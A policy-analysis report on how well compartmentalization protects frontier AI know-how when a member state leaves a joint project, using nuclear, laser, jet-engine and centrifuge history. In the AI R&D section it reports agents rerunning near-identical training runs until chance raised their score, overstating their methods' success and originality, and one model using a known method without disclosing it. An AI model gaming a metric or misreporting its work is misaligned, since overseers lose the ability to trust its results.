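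The Act was perhaps less of a turning point than it seemed in London. Lee describes recent work arguing that the United States had wanted a monopoly from the time the bomb began to look feasible. British access also ended gradually. Penney, who would later design Britain's bomb, was still learning from American ones in the summer of 1946, some months after his government had approved its first plutonium reactor. Groves had asked him to help with the tests at Bikini, and when one bomb fell wide of its target and the instruments could not record the blast properly, Penney estimated it from the crushing of several hundred petrol tins.

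### How long each field took

| Field | British access during the war | Start of post-war work | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | Wide, at Los Alamos | Penney began to assemble a team in June 1947 | Test in October 1952 |
| Research reactors | Wide, through Montreal | Staff in Montreal designed the larger one in 1945 and 1946 | Reactors running in August 1947 and July 1948 |
| Plutonium-producing reactors | None | Ministers approved the plan in December 1945 | First reactor running in October 1950 |
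| Plutonium separation | Almost none | Chemists began work on an industrial process at the end of 1946 | Impure metal in March 1952 |
| Uranium enrichment | Wide, at Berkeley and in New York | Ministers discussed a plant in October 1946 | Slightly enriched uranium in 1953, highly enriched in 1954 |

The dates do not match how much access the British had in each field. Bomb design was open to them and plutonium separation was almost closed, yet each took a little over five years. Enrichment, which Britain understood best, came last. The effect of exclusion shows in how much the staff in each field had to find out for themselves.

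Penney's team began with a nearly complete account of what it was trying to build. On 1 July 1947, within weeks of starting, Penney finished a report that described the American plutonium bomb, divided the work of copying it into tasks and listed the open questions. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Britain's First Plans for Developing an Atomic Bomb*, a page on an enthusiasts' site, the report was about as detailed as the description Fuchs gave the Soviet Union. Tuck wrote much fuller notes around the same time. The British then kept as close to the American design as they could. They still needed five years because, even with the description, they had to train machinists and build workshops. Penney had asked for 220 staff and found by mid-1948 that he needed nearly 500, and the factories did not deliver the first explosive lenses until 1952.

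One of the last uncertainties was in plutonium metallurgy, the field that Los Alamos had closed to the British. *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Gowing and Arnold, 1974), which excerpts the official history, reports that nobody could be sure the chosen plutonium alloy was practical until the first piece of metal was available at the end of 1951. Penney's metallurgists had to learn by handling it, with ten months left before the test.

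Reactors show the contrast between open and closed compartments most clearly. British staff at Montreal had already designed a sizeable research reactor. When it started up in July 1948 at Harwell, the new British research centre, it closely resembled the Oak Ridge reactor whose data Groves had let them see, partly because Britain had the same materials available. The know-how also depended on people who could have gone elsewhere. Gowing and Arnold describe civil service recruiters meeting strong hostility in Montreal, where the scientists distrusted government employment. Many came to Harwell largely because John Cockcroft, their director in Canada, was to run it.

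Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of the production reactors, knew nothing about atomic energy when the government approached him at the end of 1945. His staff first assumed that they would cool the reactors with water, as at Hanford. But water absorbs neutrons, so a reactor that suddenly loses it can run out of control, and the Americans had built in a remote place because of this danger. Britain had few such places, and Hampshire (2022) notes in *The story of the Windscale Piles* that the government realized early on that it lacked a large enough piece of land. By April 1947 Hinton had settled on gas cooling, and he eventually chose air. Construction began that September at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. The reactors worked, but they produced less than Penney had been promised because of mistakes in the design calculations.

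The British had the most to discover about separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. Hanford used a precipitation process, in which chemicals make the plutonium settle out of a solution. At Montreal, the French chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt and his section had worked on solvent extraction, which draws the plutonium into another liquid. At the end of 1946, the British authorities gave Robert Spence's team in Canada until the following September to turn solvent extraction into an industrial process. The team had twelve chemists and chemical engineers and five assistants. They had only 20 milligrams of plutonium, taken from four American rods and about enough to cover a pinhead, but they finished on time.

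Hinton then had to build a factory from test-tube results. Its parts depended on each other, and engineers believed that radiation would prevent anyone from going in to make repairs. By the summer of 1949 a pilot plant in Canada meant to check the process was a year late, and Hinton's research information was six to twelve months behind schedule. News of the first successful run reached London that June, on the morning of a crisis meeting. Windscale produced its first plutonium metal on 31 March 1952, the date Hinton had promised, though it was too impure for a bomb without more work. The separation plant ran well for twelve years. It also let operators recover the uranium, which Hanford's process wasted, so exclusion had pushed the British towards a method that was better in some ways.

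Enrichment is the strongest evidence against reading the table as a measure of secrecy. British scientists had pioneered gaseous diffusion and had seen the inside of the American electromagnetic plant. But ministers chose plutonium for the first bombs because a reactor and separation plant would cost about £20 million, against £30 million to £40 million for a diffusion plant. Knowledge from an open compartment also influenced the choice. The scientists who had stayed in Britain mostly preferred uranium-235, while those back from America had learned that plutonium was the more efficient explosive and argued for it, even though they did not know how to make it. A departing member's staff could likewise bring home a firm view of which method works best without knowing how to carry it out.

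### The French from Montreal

France was not a party to the Quebec Agreement, so it was supposed to receive no information. But in July 1944 three of the French scientists at Montreal, including Goldschmidt, told General de Gaulle about the bomb in a conversation of a few minutes during his visit to Ottawa. Goldschmidt had also worked briefly with Glenn Seaborg's plutonium chemists in Chicago in 1942, before the Americans restricted exchange, so Montreal's separation work began with some existing knowledge.

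After the war most of the group joined the new French Atomic Energy Commission. They seem to have left on an informal understanding that they would not publish what they knew or pass it to other countries, but could use it in their own work for France. Such a promise might prevent publication, but it could hardly keep a chemist from using what he knew to choose a solvent. Lew Kowarski, who had led the building of Canada's first reactor, had a small one running near Paris by December 1948, and Goldschmidt's laboratory extracted its first few milligrams of plutonium a year later. France did not test a bomb until 1960, but that date is weak evidence of what the scientists had been missing, because French governments took much longer than Britain's to decide that they wanted a bomb.

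### How much of the delay exclusion explains

American officials admitted the British where their help was useful, mostly in fields Britain already knew well, and kept them out of plutonium production, where they knew little. The British would have had more to learn in the closed fields even without the 1943 exclusion. Comparing the open and closed compartments therefore exaggerates the effect of exclusion, by an amount that nobody can measure.

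Britain was also short of money and materials. It spent £44 million (about $176 million at the wartime exchange rate) building nuclear weapons facilities between January 1946 and March 1953, whereas by 1943 the Americans already expected their project to cost more than a billion dollars. The Atomic Energy Act blocked goods as well as information. Hinton's first choice of cooling gas was helium, but it came mainly from the United States, which would not supply it for weapons work. The British government also wasted some time itself. Ministers decided in January 1947 to make a bomb and put Penney in charge, but nobody told him until May.

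The exclusion was also weaker than it looked in other ways. In 1948 the two governments agreed on a limited exchange of technical information, and the American reactor expert Walter Zinn came to Britain and explained more about how graphite swells under radiation. Hinton's engineers had to change the layout of graphite blocks that were already being machined, but they learned of the problem before the reactors were running. Canada helped even more by supplying the plutonium for British research and housing the pilot plant. Harwell made its first plutonium metal from Canadian material in December 1951, months before Windscale had any. If a state leaves a joint AI project, another current or former member may likewise supply what the rest withhold.

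The American project took 34 months from Groves's appointment to its first test. Britain took almost seven years from the approval of its plutonium reactors to its own first test, about four years longer. Missing knowledge is most likely to have caused delay in the 21 months between that approval and the start of construction at Windscale, when Hinton's staff were working out a reactor design and Spence's a chemical process that Hanford already had in some form. But they also spent those months recruiting people, finding a site and waiting for ministers, and Hanford's water-cooled design would not have suited Britain anyway. Later setbacks in the chemistry overlapped with the building of the reactors, and Hinton still met his deadline. A delay of about one year therefore seems a reasonable guess, with two as a generous upper limit. On those figures, exclusion explains about a quarter of the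 four-year difference, and at most half, though this is an illustrative estimate and not a finding of the official history.

Exclusion from a compartment slowed Britain only for a time. Fakley writes that when the two countries resumed cooperation on weapons in 1958, they found that their technology had developed in remarkably similar ways, although the British programme was much smaller. Britain had a large chemical industry, experienced physicists and a government willing to pay, so its case does not show how exclusion would affect a state without them.

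## Which frontier AI know-how can be withheld from colleagues

The British scientists who returned from Los Alamos could describe the American bomb in detail, but Britain still needed five years to build one. It lacked both codified and tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who describe codified knowledge as information that can be "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means". Tacit knowledge is the skill that comes from doing the work. Compartmentalization can keep a colleague from seeing a file, but it can do little about a skill the colleague already has. How well it protects AI know-how therefore depends on how much of that know-how is in files.

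### Lasers that nobody could build from papers

The standard study of tacit knowledge, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at each. He later interviewed people at the North American laboratories that had taught them.

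Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a place with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Four of the twelve such transfers he mapped involved people moving for a long period. Some of the gaps in the written accounts were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always contained enough to prove that its authors had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it.

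The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property then thought insignificant, and a Canadian visitor noticed this only because of his earlier experience. Another laboratory handed over equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one recipient found impossible. But a second British laboratory's laser worked with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory's worked with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

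Every laboratory that taught others to build the laser had built a working one itself. People tried twice to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and they failed both times. If training AI models is at all similar, an official who read a joint project's reports for three years would bring home less usable knowledge than an engineer who had kept its training runs going, even if the official had wider access. To know what a member could take, a project would need to record what that member's staff had done as well as what they were allowed to read.

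Collins also saw how colleagues withhold things informally. Nearly all the laboratories told him that anyone could come and look around, but many felt they were competing. Some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they did not know to ask about. One scientist said he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Staff from different members working in a mixed team could withhold things from each other in the same way. This would leave no record and would protect the project only from the people whom individual scientists happened to distrust.

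The laser is a favourable case for the theory. Collins chose a new, experimental field and admitted that it was probably unusually suitable for showing the role of tacit knowledge. AI code can be copied exactly and run on identical chips, whereas nobody could copy a home-made electrode exactly. But Collins (2001) later found something similar in a different field, attributing at least some of the delay in repeating certain measurements on sapphire to tacit knowledge.

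### Copying a bomb from a description

MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) applied the same idea to a project closer in scale to frontier AI. It drew on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and on the histories of national bomb programmes. The version in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* starts with how badly the physicists underestimated the job. The first plan for Los Alamos, in 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, mostly because of practical engineering problems that nobody had foreseen from the physics.

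The weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even the best computer programs did not replace judgement, which they had learned from senior colleagues and from nuclear tests. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that no more than a few dozen American designers were fully experienced. Some designers may have stressed judgement because they opposed a ban on testing, but the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement was important.

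The evidence from other countries is more mixed. Soviet designers had Klaus Fuchs's detailed description of the bomb but nobody who had worked at Los Alamos. They had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Britain had both a description and some of the people from Los Alamos but took five years, so the dates alone show no benefit from experienced staff. However, Stalin gave the bomb the highest priority while Britain was short of money, and both countries also had to produce plutonium. MacKenzie therefore concludes that such dates don't show how long the design itself takes.

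The specific failures are better evidence. British scientists wrote a working manual from memory, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not attack. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a tested bomb design, and Pakistan still needed several years to master implosion. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies and obtained relevant computer programs, but had no bomb by 1991. An Israeli air raid had destroyed its reactor, but Iraq also lacked skilled staff.

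Some facts count against the theory. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they did, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But they only had to produce a design, the part that is easiest to write down. It is harder to explain why every other country's first test seems to have worked, and MacKenzie concedes that this is evidence against a strong version of the argument.

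Returning experts could therefore save their country many mistakes, but only in the work they had done themselves. They would also need a project at home that could use their knowledge. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what else a nuclear state needs, including money, processing plants and institutions that can manage a large construction project. For AI, the list would include chips and electricity.

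### AI agents and an unseen training method

The closest AI counterpart to the laser study tested AI agents rather than people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research organisation Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, self-distillation policy optimization, has a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had not been trained on it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and cut them off from the internet.

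Each agent got 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one AI chip running for about four months, at a cost of thousands of dollars. It had to come up with an idea, write the code, run experiments and improve on a strong existing method. Epoch AI then compared its improvement with that of the human method. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human gain. But its method slowed training, and both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. After correcting for this, Owen and Bye credit Sol with 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from older methods it already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

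The training data of two newer models probably described the human method. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest by partly rebuilding the method without disclosing it. The other, Fable 5.1, tried to implement the method but stopped after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of these attempts matched the paper's result, so Owen and Bye suggest that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as having them, which is much like what Collins found about lasers.

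The experiment tested only one method, and Astra was newer as well as better informed, so knowing the method cannot explain all of its score. The result may also soon be out of date. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. For a joint project, the bigger limitation is that the agents worked without human help. A departing member would have researchers to direct the agents, and some of those researchers might have used the secret method themselves. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what an outsider could do with a leaked idea than to what a former member could do.

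### Ranking AI know-how by how well a compartment protects it

These studies suggest a rough order, based on judgement rather than measurement, from the know-how that a compartment protects best to the know-how it barely protects.

| Know-how | Protection | What a returning researcher remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and data sets | Good, if nobody has copied them | Nothing usable |
| Exact settings and code | Fairly good | The outline and a few numbers |
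| The fact that a method works | Poor | All of it |
| Research judgement and debugging skill | Almost none | Whatever they learned by doing the work |

Weights are easy to protect because nobody can memorize them. Someone could use a model every day for three years without learning any of them. Nobody can memorize a data set of a million graded answers either, although the graders would remember some of their instructions. This protection depends on the member never having held a copy. A host state may already have a readable copy unless encryption or sealed hardware prevents it. A member can also get part of the benefit without the weights by recording the model's answers and training another model on them.

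Exact settings and code are too detailed to remember in full. An engineer who worked on a run may remember its learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. But a large run depends on many other settings that other people chose, and the best value for one model may be wrong for a bigger one. The British had the same problem after the war, when they had to repeat experiments because the detailed numbers were still at Los Alamos. Withholding these details is only fairly good protection, because a competent team that can pay for the trials can find working settings by trial and error.

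The fact that a method works can be stated in a sentence, and a researcher who has heard it cannot unlearn it. In the Epoch AI case, that fact would be that a model improves if it learns from its own mistakes. Colleagues might hear it over lunch, or guess it when a team suddenly receives more chips. A rival could use it to decide which experiments are worth paying for. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top-priority programme, and because it knew that the Americans had made a plutonium bomb, it could concentrate on plutonium first. MacKenzie also notes that, of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three did so faster than the United States had. The Epoch AI result is a reason not to overrate the value of knowing that a method works, since even with the idea, models failed to reproduce its full benefit.

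Debugging skill and research judgement are the hardest to withhold because they are not in any document. If a model's error rate suddenly jumps during a training run, the cause could be a faulty chip, bad data or too high a learning rate. An engineer who has seen this happen twenty times will often know where to look first. Judgement matters just as much when a new method disappoints and someone has to decide whether the idea is wrong or the code has a bug. Fable 5.1 faced that decision and gave up on a method that was known to work. If the project kept a member's people off this work to withhold the skill, it would also lose their labour. People who do learn the skill can teach it at home, but only to those who work alongside them.

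Much of the know-how in a joint project mixes different kinds of knowledge. The recipe for a model, for example, includes the fact that a certain training stage helps, the exact data proportions for that stage, and somebody's sense of when to stop it. Compartmentalizing the recipe would mostly protect the proportions, and only until they became outdated.

### Files taken and knowledge remembered

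Trade-secret cases are mostly about files. In the best-documented recent case, American prosecutors first charged former Google engineer Linwei Ding in 2024. SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026) reports that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents on Google's AI infrastructure while still working there. He founded a company in China in 2023, and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* (2026) describes documents that, according to prosecutors, showed plans to copy and upgrade Google's computing platform for Chinese needs.

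In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called his conduct "a calculated breach of trust". On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He found too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government, and he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, which is quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

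The trade-secret convictions stand for now, but Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

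Prosecutors could build this case because the pages existed and they could show that Ding had them. He had also learned a great deal from working at Google, but his conviction did not cover that knowledge. A case brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began with a similar accusation in August 2025, when it sued an engineer for allegedly copying confidential files before he left for a job at OpenAI.

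Researchers take far more know-how with them in memory than in files. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory. Such an employer immediately gets the researchers' judgement, and probably some idea of which methods are worth trying, even if the recruits bring no documents and keep every promise.

A joint project can more easily prove that someone copied a file than that they used a secret they remembered. Suppose a departing member's laboratory starts using the project's data proportions six months after its staff return. If the project's records show that one of them downloaded the file, the project has evidence. If not, an engineer may have remembered the numbers, or the laboratory may have found them independently. Independent discovery is plausible, since Collins notes that a British and a French laboratory were no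 more than six months behind the Canadians with an advanced version of the TEA laser, although the Canadians had kept theirs secret. Confidentiality duties can cover remembered secrets too, but they are much harder to enforce without a file.

The espionage ruling depended on whether Ding had intended to help a foreign government, which was hard to prove because he was starting a company. A departing member's government would not need to hide its role, because it would be employing its own returning citizens.

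### When AI writes the code

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. They also increasingly write the tests and check the results, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). At OpenAI, researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol for tasks ranging from debugging training systems to running experiments. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of another model's training by itself, from rather vague instructions. Anthropic has said that in the routine work its Claude models can now handle, humans make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

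Delegating work to AI agents probably makes some know-how easier to withhold. An engineer who once would have spent a night looking for a fault might now ask an agent to find it. A log on the project's servers then records what the agent tried and why, and the engineer learns less. The instructions and tools that staff write for their agents are stored there too, and they record some of the staff's judgement. If the project closes the engineer's account on the day their government withdraws, the logs, instructions and tools all stay with the project. We don't know how much difference this makes, because nobody seems to have measured how much skill researchers lose, or never gain, by delegating in this way.

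However, the logs create a new risk because they may hold the settings, failed experiments and reasons for each decision in one searchable place, which compartments are supposed to prevent. An agent that can read several compartments can combine their contents, just as a person with that access can, and when it answers a question it might reveal material from the others to someone cleared for only one. A project would therefore have to put its agents on access lists too.

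AI also helps the state that leaves. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, with the help of either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the other group did in eight. Because the experiment compares two AI models, it does not show how much AI helps compared with none. It does suggest that the project would slow a departing member's work by cutting off its access to the newest models. But the member could still buy or download other models, and these improve quickly. Import AI cites METR's estimates that the longest tasks AI can complete about half the time grew from those that take a skilled person 30 seconds in 2022 to those that take about 12 hours by the spring of 2026.

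In some kinds of research, agents already do better than a short effort by experts. Anthropic set nine agents to work on training a strong model using labels from a weaker one. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent within five days, for about $18,000. This looks very different from the Epoch AI result, although a computer could check the score in both tasks. One likely reason is that Epoch AI's agents had to match an invention good enough to publish, while Anthropic's had to beat a week of tuning.

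AI agents do worse on tasks without a clear score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results.

If these findings hold, other AI systems will weaken secrecy about exact settings and code more than secrecy about anything else. A returning researcher who remembers that a method works could describe it to a team of AI agents and have them search for the settings, as long as the agents have a score to aim for. Missing weights and data would remain a serious obstacle. There is little point in guarding know-how that any member could get from a commercial model, so a project could review its work task by task before choosing its compartments. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET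 for AI R&D* provides the kind of list it could use, dividing a frontier company's research into more than sixty tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far AI can automate each.

Iraq could buy equipment but could not hire the people who knew how to use it. Unlike a furnace, AI supplies some of the skill itself, but someone still has to judge its work. Both agents in the Epoch AI experiment overstated how successful and original their methods were, and it took experienced researchers to notice. A departing member would have such researchers because the joint project would have trained them.

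## Dividing work by nation or by mixed team

What a departing member's researchers know depends largely on which teams they worked in. A joint project could divide its work into national modules, each staffed entirely by one member, or into mixed teams, staffed by skill with people from several members. National modules keep each member from learning much outside its own part, but if a member leaves, the project loses everyone who worked on that part. If the teams are mixed, each loses only a few people, but the departing member may have had someone in almost every team.

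No group of states has tried either arrangement for frontier AI, so the practical evidence comes from a jet engine and a uranium centrifuge, whose makers had to work with partners they did not fully trust. The numbers in the next two subsections come from illustrative calculations.

### Ten compartments and eight members

Suppose that eight states employ 160 researchers and engineers in ten compartments of sixteen people. This is only one plausible way to divide the work.

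| Compartment | What its staff know | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, cleaning methods and proportions | Which skills the trained model lacks |
| Architecture | The model's design and the small experiments behind it | What the cluster can run efficiently |
| Pretraining | Settings for the largest runs, and how to rescue a failing one | Data, architecture and cluster software |
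| Reinforcement learning | Training environments, graders and the order of the later stages | A pretrained model |
| Safety training | How to shape the model's behaviour | The model and its test results |
| Evaluation | What the model can do and where it fails | Every new version of the model |
| Cluster software | How to spread training over many chips | The architecture |
| Data-centre operations | Network layout, faults and repairs | The timetable of runs |
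| Serving | How to run the finished model cheaply | The architecture and the weights |
| Security | Who can see what, and where the weights are | Some knowledge of every compartment |

Data-centre staff need to know when a run will start and how many chips it will use, but not what the model is learning. Evaluation staff see far more because they test every version. If they also know what changed between versions, they can work out which ideas succeeded, which makes evaluation an integration point.

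If the project divides work by nation, two of the eight members might each run two compartments, and the other six might each run one. If it uses mixed teams, each member might send twenty people, and the project could also limit each member's group to four compartments.

| Arrangement | What one member covers | What the project loses if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| National modules | 1 or 2 compartments | All 16 people in each |
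| Mixed teams, random placement | 8.8 compartments on average | About 2 of the 16 people in each |
| Mixed teams, limit of four | 4 compartments | 5 of the 16 people in each of the four |

Losing a national module would do more harm than losing sixteen people normally would, because nobody else would have seen how they worked. The project could insist on keeping copies of their code and logs, but it would lose their debugging skill. A member that ran the cluster software by itself could also use the threat of leaving to win unrelated disputes. Training understudies from other countries would reduce both dangers, but each understudy would add to what another member knows.

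### Counting what a nation knows

The figure of 8.8 extends the earlier example, in which a member with twenty staff had somebody in 88 per cent of the compartments. If each of n people joins one of k equal compartments at random, the chance that a given compartment has none of them is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, so they cover an average of k(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ) compartments.

| Nationals in the project | Compartments covered, out of ten | Chance of covering all ten | Compartments with at least three nationals |
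|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.04% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 21% | 3.2 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 63% | 5.9 |

Reducing a member's headcount is an inefficient way to limit what it knows. The project would have to admit only five of a member's people to limit its knowledge to about four compartments through headcount alone.

These results assume that returning staff pool what they know and that one person can bring home all the knowledge in a compartment. The first assumption is reasonable if their government employs them all in one laboratory. The second is doubtful, since the laser builders and bomb designers had skills that no single colleague could fully pass on. If a country needs three people from a compartment to use its knowledge, twenty returning nationals bring home about three usable compartments instead of nearly nine. The number needed probably varies by compartment. One person could report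 that a new architecture works, but it would take several to rebuild the cluster software.

Random placement is also an optimistic assumption. A government that wanted to learn everything could propose a candidate for each compartment and cover all ten with ten people. Ordinary career moves have much the same effect. If ten nationals each work in three different compartments over the years, they cover 9.7 of the ten on average, slightly more than thirty people who never move would.

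Teams of unequal size help the project. If a departing member has twenty nationals on the staff, there is only a one-in-three chance that any of them works in a team with 2 per cent of the staff, so the most valuable knowledge is safest in the smallest teams.

A limit of four compartments per member works whether the member sends twenty people or two hundred. The project would have to count every compartment a person has ever worked in, because people remember their old jobs, as Klaus Fuchs did when he moved from uranium enrichment to bomb design. It would also have to rule out some combinations, because a member whose four compartments were data, architecture, pretraining and reinforcement learning would have most of the recipe for the model.

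The limit is weaker against members that leave together. Two members with four randomly chosen compartments each would cover 6.4 between them on average, and three would cover 7.8. The limit would also sometimes force the project to turn away the best candidate for a job because of their nationality.

### A jet engine with a locked core

The CFM56 engine, which powers many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s, came from a partnership in which one partner at first had no access to the other's technology. In April 1970 executives of Snecma, the French state engine maker now called Safran Aircraft Engines, proposed to General Electric (GE) that they build an airliner engine together. GE wanted to use the core of the engine it was developing for the American B-1 bomber. The core is the centre of a jet engine, where a compressor squeezes air, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas drives a turbine. Snecma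 would make the parts around the core, including the large fan at the front.

In 1972 the American government refused GE a licence to export the core. According to *Bowled Over With A Feather*, a company history published by GE (Kennedy 2019), the Treasury Secretary objected that France would get technology that American taxpayers had paid for, years before the B-1 entered service. The Defense Department also feared the technology would end up in Soviet hands, according to FlightGlobal.

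GE returned in early 1973 with a compromise. President Nixon's economic adviser, Flanigan, explained its terms to him that year in *Revised Proposal for Export of the B–1 Bomber Engine to France*. GE would delay exporting the core from 1973 to late 1974, take charge of integrating the core and the French parts into one engine, and do the most sensitive testing in the United States. The Defense Department still considered the physical safeguards inadequate and wanted a formal agreement between the two governments. Flanigan recommended granting the licence on condition that France sign one, and Nixon approved.

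Flanigan wrote that the plan reduced many of the security risks without eliminating them, and that the venture would make Snecma a stronger competitor in the long run. But the engine would cost about $350 million to develop, GE seemed unwilling to pay for it alone, and a refusal might have encouraged the Europeans to form their own engine consortium. A state deciding how much to reveal to partners in an AI project would face a similar choice, since partners it shuts out may start a rival project.

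The first complete engine ran in Ohio in June 1974. When assembly began in France, GE shipped finished cores to a locked room in Snecma's factory, which even Snecma's president could not enter. Workers brought the French parts to the room, GE employees attached them to the core, and the assembled engine came out. The engineers still had to agree on exactly how the two halves would meet. *CFM56 Turbofan Engines*, a paper on managing the programme from its early years, treats defining and controlling these interfaces as a separate task, alongside integration and security.

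The partners still divide the engine much as before, but with far less secrecy. According to a sponsored feature in FlightGlobal for the venture's fiftieth anniversary, GE develops and builds the core, while Safran is responsible for the fan, the gearbox and the low-pressure compressor and turbine. Each company owns the intellectual property in its own parts. GE sends assembled cores to France, Safran sends its sections to the United States, and each of the three assembly lines can produce every version of the current engine. The two engineering teams are open with each other about technology, but neither company tells the other its costs.

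If the partnership ended now, each company would leave with deep knowledge of its own half. This doesn't show how much the locked room held Snecma back. In a later joint venture with the Russian firm NPO Saturn, Snecma took charge of the core and left the cooler parts to its partner, but it had been making military engines long before it worked with GE.

### Centrifuges that their owners may not open

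Urenco enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to separate lighter uranium atoms from slightly heavier ones. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set it up under a 1970 treaty. Because the same machines can make reactor fuel or material for bombs, the partners restrict knowledge of the design even among themselves. A separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), now develops and makes the centrifuges. Urenco and the French company Orano (formerly Areva) each own half of it.

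Neither of ETC's owners may see how its centrifuges work. In the UK Government's *Cardiff Agreement* (2005), the treaty that brought France in, the four governments promise that holding shares in ETC will not give anyone access to classified information. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes the resulting plants as black boxes, because the companies that run them cannot access the technology inside. Paul Dawson of ETC told the trade journal *NuclearFuel* that "the interesting things in a centrifuge plant are what's inside the covers", and that Areva would not see them. The article quoting him is reprinted in *François Fillon visite l'usine Georges-Besse2 au Tricastin* (2009), by the campaign group Réseau "Sortir du nucléaire". It also reports that Russia built three plants in China on this model, and that the Chinese operators do not see the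 components even when the Russians remove a machine.

The black-box arrangements have a few exceptions, which Hibbs and Rengifo call "gray" areas. Regulators needed some design information to judge whether the plants were safe, and people who assembled centrifuges on site needed some to do their work. If an AI project supplied its members with a sealed model, their safety agencies would probably demand some design information too.

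Black-box supply also gives partners leverage over one another. In June 2026 Urenco announced that Britain had asked for its help in enriching uranium for military reactors. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), the treaties do not forbid a separate British plant for this purpose. But Britain would most likely equip it with ETC's centrifuges, and the Netherlands, Germany or France could block the sale through its representatives in the company, though the panel expects them to approve it. Britain, a founding member that still owns a third of Urenco, apparently finds it more practical to ask its partners for centrifuges than to build its own.

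Some ETC staff still have to know how the centrifuges work, so the black-box arrangement leaves the problem of mixed teams unsolved within ETC. Under the Cardiff Agreement, anyone who sees papers graded confidential or above needs authorization from a national agency, which must take need-to-know into account. Citizens of countries other than the four members need unanimous approval from a committee of the four governments. The agreement does not limit how much of the technology one member's citizens may collectively know.

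### The translator

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to set up Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. He joined FDO, an Amsterdam research laboratory and subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972 (Laufer, 2005, *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*). Khan never worked for Urenco itself, as a British member of parliament pointed out (Hansard, 1979), but he toured the enrichment plant at Almelo without clearance within a week of starting at FDO.

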